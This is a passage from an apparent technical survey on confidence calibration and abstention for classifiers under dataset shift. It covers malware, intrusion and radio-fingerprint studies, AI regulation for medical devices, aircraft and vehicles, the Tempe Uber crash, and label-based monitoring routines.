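Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, therefore tried scores from an ensemble of ten neural networks. They used three measures of uncertainty. The first is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, the second is the entropy of their averaged prediction, and the third is the difference between the two:

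$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{entropy of the average}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

If one network gives a file a 0.9 probability of being malware and another gives it 0.1, the average of their entropies is 0.33 and the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69. The difference of 0.37 measures their disagreement. If both give 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction is again 0.69, but the difference is zero.

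The team trained on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, and combined the networks with boosted decision trees. The system correctly classified 99.5% of other EMBER files and 99.2% of files from 2019 and 2020, but only 72% of the UCSB collection, which consists of *packed* programs. Packing compresses or scrambles a program's code. Malware authors use it to hide from scanners, and ordinary companies use it to protect their software.

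Nearly all the errors on packed files were false alarms. The system classified 84% of the harmless packed files as malware and missed only 1% of the malicious ones, so it had probably learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. The table compares ways of rejecting predictions on these files, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Rule | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected | Errors among accepted predictions |
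|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 28% |
| Threshold on probability | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Threshold on ensemble disagreement | 36% | 45% | 20% |
| Threshold on entropy of the average | 24% | 59% | 19% |
| Conformal evaluation with probability | 23% | 50% | 15% |

The last row uses one neural network with the trees, and the others use the full ensemble. That version of conformal evaluation rejected 112,049 of 223,302 correct predictions. It would have sent about 180,000 files to analysts, including the wrong predictions it rejected. Reviewing them would take more than 2,200 days at 80 files a day, the estimate cited for Android apps.

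A conformal method that used ensemble uncertainty as its score accepted 16% of wrong predictions, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Yumlembam and colleagues describe the share of correct predictions it accepted as competitive. If that share was also about half, roughly 11% of the accepted predictions would still be wrong, which is an improvement but far above the error rate on ordinary files.

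Without a shift, the ensemble score did worse than probabilities. On EMBER, conformal evaluation with probabilities accepted 7% of the wrong predictions and rejected 11% of the correct ones. With the entropy of the average as the score, both figures were about 18%. Probabilities also did better on the newer files from 2019 and 2020. An operator would therefore have to expect something like packed files before choosing the ensemble score, and validation data from EMBER would favour probabilities.

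*Transcendent* set its thresholds by maximising F1 among accepted predictions while capping the share rejected, for example at 15%. Yumlembam and colleagues instead balanced the share of correct predictions accepted against the share of wrong ones rejected, using their harmonic mean. That measure doesn't account for how rare errors are. On EMBER, a probability threshold chosen this way rejected 1,400 wrong predictions but also 27,478 correct ones. With the costs used earlier, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, the reviews would cost 144,000 and save 140,000, which is slightly worse than accepting every prediction.

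### Network traffic that an opponent can alter

Packing predates these detectors, but an intruder can change network traffic in response to a detector. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested whether conformal guarantees hold under such changes. The classifier was an eight-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned to label connections as normal or as a type of attack. Li set a 95% coverage target, calibrated on 300 unaltered connections, and then randomly changed only properties that a sender can influence. The table shows coverage on three public data sets.

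| Data set | Ordinary threshold | Weighted threshold | Threshold from similarly altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The ordinary threshold failed on all three, and weighting didn't restore the target coverage on any. With stronger changes on RT-IoT2022, weighted coverage was 0.16, 0.73 and 0.64 in three repetitions of the same experiment. Li attributes this to a lack of overlap between old and new traffic, which makes the threshold depend on the few calibration cases with large weights.

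Calibrating on traffic altered in the same random way made the calibration and test cases exchangeable again, and coverage returned to about 95%. But the prediction sets for CIC-IDS-2018 contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, which hardly helps an analyst. The model ranked the true label first in only 32% of those cases, and adjusting the threshold can't change that ranking. On HIKARI-2021, the true label was always among the top two, and most sets contained a single label.

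Coverage for some rare attack types was only 0.48 to 0.60 even after this recalibration, which was also not visible in the average. Computing a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest coverage to 0.98 on HIKARI-2021 and 0.94 on CIC-IDS-2018, but made prediction sets noticeably larger on HIKARI-2021.

All of these tests used random changes. An opponent who can see the model's scores can instead choose the most damaging change, and the recalibrated threshold then no longer matches the traffic. When Li tested such an opponent on CIC-IDS-2018, the threshold's coverage fell to about 0.87 for one language model and to between 0.76 and 0.79 for another. The theory for weighting doesn't apply here either, because it requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance and independent of the calibration data.

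Li also proves a weaker guarantee for arbitrary changes. Coverage is at least $1 - \alpha - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the *total variation distance* between the old and new score distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. With a 95% target and $\delta = 0.10$, coverage is at least 85%. An operator can't know $\delta$ before seeing labelled attacks, so the formula is more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for preventing one.

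A more reliable defence is to leave out every feature that the sender can influence, including those computed from such features. The opponent's changes then have no effect on the score, and the ordinary guarantee applies without any assumption about how the opponent chooses them. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attempts altered the input that the restricted model received, whereas the same kind of attack had reduced coverage almost to zero when the model used all features. However, leaving out features lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from over 99% to between 86% and 92%. The guarantee also depends on correctly identifying what an opponent can influence, which Li did by trial and tested on one data set.

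### Identifying radio transmitters under new conditions

Two radio transmitters of the same model send slightly different signals because their components aren't identical. A classifier can learn these differences and use them to check a device's identity. The signal also depends on the distance, the receiver and the surroundings, so the classifier may learn their effects instead. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, trained six types of classifier on five data sets and found that accuracy fell by 39 percentage points on average when these conditions changed.

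Their system leaves the classifier unchanged and decides whether to accept each prediction, reject it or defer the decision. Besides the classifier's confidence and its lead over the second choice, the system uses four kinds of evidence:

- how often the prediction stays the same over 20 slightly altered copies of the signal
- how close the signal's internal features are to those of training signals from the predicted device
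- how similar the recording conditions are to those in training
- whether basic properties of the signal, such as its power and variation, look normal

A logistic regression trained on labelled signals from the old conditions combines whatever evidence is available into a trust score. Extra penalties apply when the evidence is unusually weak. A small language model chooses which check to run next, but does not help calculate the score or make the decision.

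The last three checks work much like conformal evaluation. The second, for example, measures the share of the predicted device's training signals whose features are further from that device's typical features than the new signal's are. But because the classifier trained on those signals, a new signal will tend to look more unusual than it should, even under familiar conditions. Liu and colleagues don't claim a coverage guarantee.

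The table shows results for predictions that the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence under new conditions.

| Data set | What changed | Share accepted | Error rate before | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | Location | 20% | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| WiSig | Day | 28% | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| ORACLE | Distance | 51% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| LoRa | Day | 99% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| NetSTAR | Day | 98% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
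| Mean | | 60% | 39.6% | 32.4% |

The means give each data set equal weight, and they hide very different results. On ORACLE the system set aside half of the confident predictions, but the rest were wrong just as often. On LoRa it accepted almost everything, although half of it was wrong. Signals from a different day may still look familiar to every check, in which case evidence based on the old conditions can't reveal the errors. (The LoRa figures are probably averages over several classifiers, because removing under 1% of the predictions from a single pool couldn't lower the error rate by 1.5 points.)

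When Liu and colleagues accepted the same number of predictions by confidence alone, the error rate was higher, especially at low acceptance rates, so the improvement isn't only due to accepting fewer predictions. Each of the four checks helped on every data set. For example, removing the altered copies raised the error rate on WiSig from 19% to 26% at a fixed acceptance rate. The checks increased the average time per signal from 1.8 to 29 milliseconds, mostly because of the altered copies.

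With the same error and review costs as before, accepting a group of predictions is worthwhile only if at most 5% are wrong. NetSTAR met that limit without the system, and only Bluetooth met it because of the system. Even for Bluetooth the saving was small, since accepting 203 of 1,000 confident predictions and checking the rest by hand would cost about 4,700, compared with 5,000 for checking them all.

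## Deployment rules for medical devices, aircraft, road vehicles and EU high-risk AI

Regulators have mostly let companies decide what share of the answers their systems act on may be wrong, for example at most 5%. As of December 2026, none of the main rules for AI in medical devices, aircraft and road vehicles, or for "high-risk" AI in the EU, sets a maximum calibration error. They address the problem indirectly, through tests on representative data, stated operating conditions and monitoring after release.

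| Rules | Binding? | Calibration | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned | Mandatory |
| US draft guidance on AI medical devices | No | Recommended for some devices | Recommended, mandatory for some devices |
| European guidance on machine learning in aviation | No | No set test, but systems should indicate how reliable an output is | Recommended, including checks on inputs |
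| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Voluntary | Not mentioned in their published scopes | Recommended |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes systems as high-risk if they are used in fields such as hiring, education and biometrics, or as safety parts of certain products. Under Article 13, the supplier of such a system must state its tested accuracy, the metrics used and any foreseeable circumstances that could change the result. Where appropriate, the supplier must also report performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that human supervisors be able to override or stop the system, and that the supplier help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Under Article 72, suppliers must keep collecting and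 analysing performance data after release.

None of these articles mentions calibration. A supplier could declare an accuracy of 90% and show users a confidence of 0.99 on every answer without breaking an explicit rule. A regulator might object under Article 13, which requires that users can interpret the output, but that would depend on how the regulator reads the article. Technical standards written to support the Act could add a calibration test.

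The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's post *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2024 Act put medical devices in the second group and left cars and aircraft mostly to their own laws. For now, suppliers don't have to comply with Articles 13 to 15.

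### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more specific advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI. It isn't binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if they meet the law. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

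The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain any calibration of a model's output. Devices that predict how a patient will fare may need a calibration analysis, and the agency lists calibration plots among the suitable methods for continuous risk scores. But its examples of metrics for the device's label are measures such as sensitivity, predictive values and the c-statistic. A doctor who reads only the label may therefore not learn whether about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% go on to have the predicted outcome.

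The draft also covers dataset shift. Models can learn features specific to one scanner or clinic, so test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. After release, a monitoring plan should look for changes in patients, disease frequency, input data and users' behaviour. The FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared as equivalent to one already on the market, but it can require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval in its strictest review process. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a request for public comment in which the FDA acknowledges that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks don't predict well how a device will behave in changing conditions.

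In the draft, the FDA also warns about abstention, where a device declines to classify some inputs. Suppose two skin-disease apps receive the same 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 as low quality and gets 760 of the other 800 right, or 95%. App B rejects 20 and gets 882 of the other 980 right, or 90%. App A's higher accuracy may come from rejecting photographs that were difficult rather than poor. The FDA suggests a worst-case check that counts every rejected case as an error, which gives 76% for A and 88% for B.

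Recalibrating a device changes its output, so the manufacturer may need permission to do it. The FDA's final but non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how to get permission in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. It can then make those changes without a new application, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan could, for instance, provide for refitting the temperature every three months on 500 newly labelled scans and testing it on 500 others, but it would help less with a shift that nobody foresaw.

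### Aircraft and road vehicles

The EU Aviation Safety Agency's current concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. The applicant should define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as altitude, weather and light. The system should check that its inputs stay within that domain and indicate how reliable its output is, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. This is close to recommending calibration, because an indication of reliability is only useful if it matches how often the system is right. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

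ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that cars cause when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to recognise a cyclist against a low sun. Engineers reduce the risk from known triggering conditions like this one and search for unknown ones, and they continue both after the car is on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI components, including the risk from wrong outputs. A classifier that becomes overconfident in fog would fit within either framework. Both are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them.

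### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had reported no sensor or system failure. The table shows how the car's classification of her changed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

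| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
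| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted either that she would stay still or that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally does. The software could recognise pedestrians, but it never classified her as one, and it was not built to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk.

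The car's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such situations because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. By then, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact.

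The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, among other factors. On the report's evidence, the crash wasn't a calibration failure, and better probabilities might not have helped. Even if the classifier had given "vehicle" 0.4, "other" 0.35 and "bicycle" 0.25, the software would still have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever the most probable class changed. The repeated changes were a sign of uncertainty that could be detected without labels, but the design made the prediction worse when they occurred. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

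### What a deployer can monitor without labels

Most deployed classifiers produce answers much faster than anyone can check them, so monitoring usually starts with the inputs. A hospital can track image brightness, missing values, patients' ages and the share of scans from each machine. A common summary is the *population stability index*, where $p_i$ is the old share of category $i$ and $q_i$ the new one:

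$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If one scanner's share of the inputs falls from 90% to 50% and the other's rises from 10% to 50%, the population stability index is 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change. The index measures how much the inputs have changed, not whether the classifier makes more mistakes. A new scanner may not affect accuracy, and concept drift can make a model much less accurate even when the inputs stay the same.

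Mean confidence seems more closely related to accuracy, and a deployer can use confidence to estimate accuracy in two ways. The simpler way is to subtract the fall in mean confidence from the old accuracy. The other, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the share of new cases with confidence above a threshold chosen on old data. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and takes half its scans on the new machine in the first month and all of them in the second.

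| Scans | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Estimate from fall in confidence | Estimate from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 90% | 0.94 | 90% | 90% |
| First month | 80% | 0.93 | 89% | 88% |
| Second month | 70% | 0.92 | 88% | 86% |

Accuracy has fallen by 20 points, but neither method triggers an alarm set for an estimated fall of five points. Of 1,000 scans in the second month, 860 are above the threshold but only 700 are classified correctly, so at least 160 confident errors are counted as correct. A monitor based on mean confidence would also have missed most of the drop in accuracy when Seligmann and colleagues tested a single network on corrupted photographs.

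A deployer can still use these signals as a reason to check labels sooner. The signals can't replace labels, because a deployer can't tell from unlabelled inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred.

### A monitoring and recalibration routine

The routine starts before release with a written list of operating conditions the software can check, such as approved scanner models, image resolution and patient age. Inputs outside the list go straight to a person. The list also has to match what happens under those conditions. Uber's self-driving software only worked on mapped routes, and its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators had sometimes encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software was not designed to account for them.

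Next, staff label a random sample of the answers that the system acted on, because labels from the uncertain cases sent to reviewers show little about the rest. Say the system acts on answers with at least 0.95 confidence, and specialists check 50 of them every week. If 5% are wrong, they should find two or three errors. The hospital might set a trigger at six:

| True error rate | Chance of six or more errors in a week |
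|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |

This trigger would cause a false alarm about twice a year. It would have a 95% probability of detecting an error rate of 15% within two weeks, but would take two or three weeks on average to detect an error rate of 10%. Combining several weeks of labels makes small changes easier to detect but slows the response. A sudden change in the inputs can serve as a second trigger, which leads to more cases being labeled that week.

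Once a trigger goes off, the system should switch to its fallback before anyone looks for the cause. The fallback might be a higher confidence threshold, or human review of every case. Engineers then collect new labels and check whether right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If so, refitting the temperature may be enough; otherwise, the model needs retraining or replacing. Either way, they should test the result on labels they didn't use for the fit.

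A fallback works only if it has enough capacity. If the system normally handles 800 of 1,000 weekly scans, having radiologists review all of them increases their workload fivefold. In Tempe, the fallback was one operator with about a second to react. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second operator.

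### The case against relying on calibration

Calibration is an average, and the average can hide a group for which the system fails. The toxic-comment classifier that Seligmann and colleagues tested, for example, was well calibrated overall but far too confident about comments that mention one demographic group. *Subgroup calibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within each group $g$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p,\, G = g) = p$$

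Calibration is harder to check within individual patient groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of 50 a week takes about 40 weeks to include 100 of them, so staff have to sample small groups more heavily. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 groups and a separate weekly check of 50 cases for each, at least one group would set off the trigger above in more than half of weeks, even if nothing was wrong. The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, among others. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, the FDA doesn't expect a sample large enough for a firm conclusion about that group, so a submission can follow this advice and still miss overconfidence in a small group.

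Another objection is that good calibration could make reviewers worse at noticing errors. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, and the Tempe operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. If answers shown with 0.98 confidence are right 49 times out of 50 for a year, reviewers have good reason to stop looking closely. When the inputs shift, the system may still show 0.98, and the reviewers will be out of practice at finding errors.

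Better supervision can reduce this risk. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and added a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. A hospital could mix in scans with known answers, including some that the model misclassified, and count how many of these errors its reviewers catch. When a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA recommends testing how doctors perform with the device, in addition to testing the model alone.

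These objections are good reasons not to treat a low ECE as proof of safety, but deployers still need a confidence score. A system that abstains needs a threshold for when to answer, and deployers can set it according to the consequences of errors only if they know how often answers above it are wrong. For a fixed threshold, they can measure that error rate directly for each important group, without calibrating every confidence value.

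Risk estimates have to be accurate across the whole range in which patients might decide differently, not just at a single threshold. One patient may accept surgery to avoid a 10% risk of cancer, while another would accept it only at 30%.
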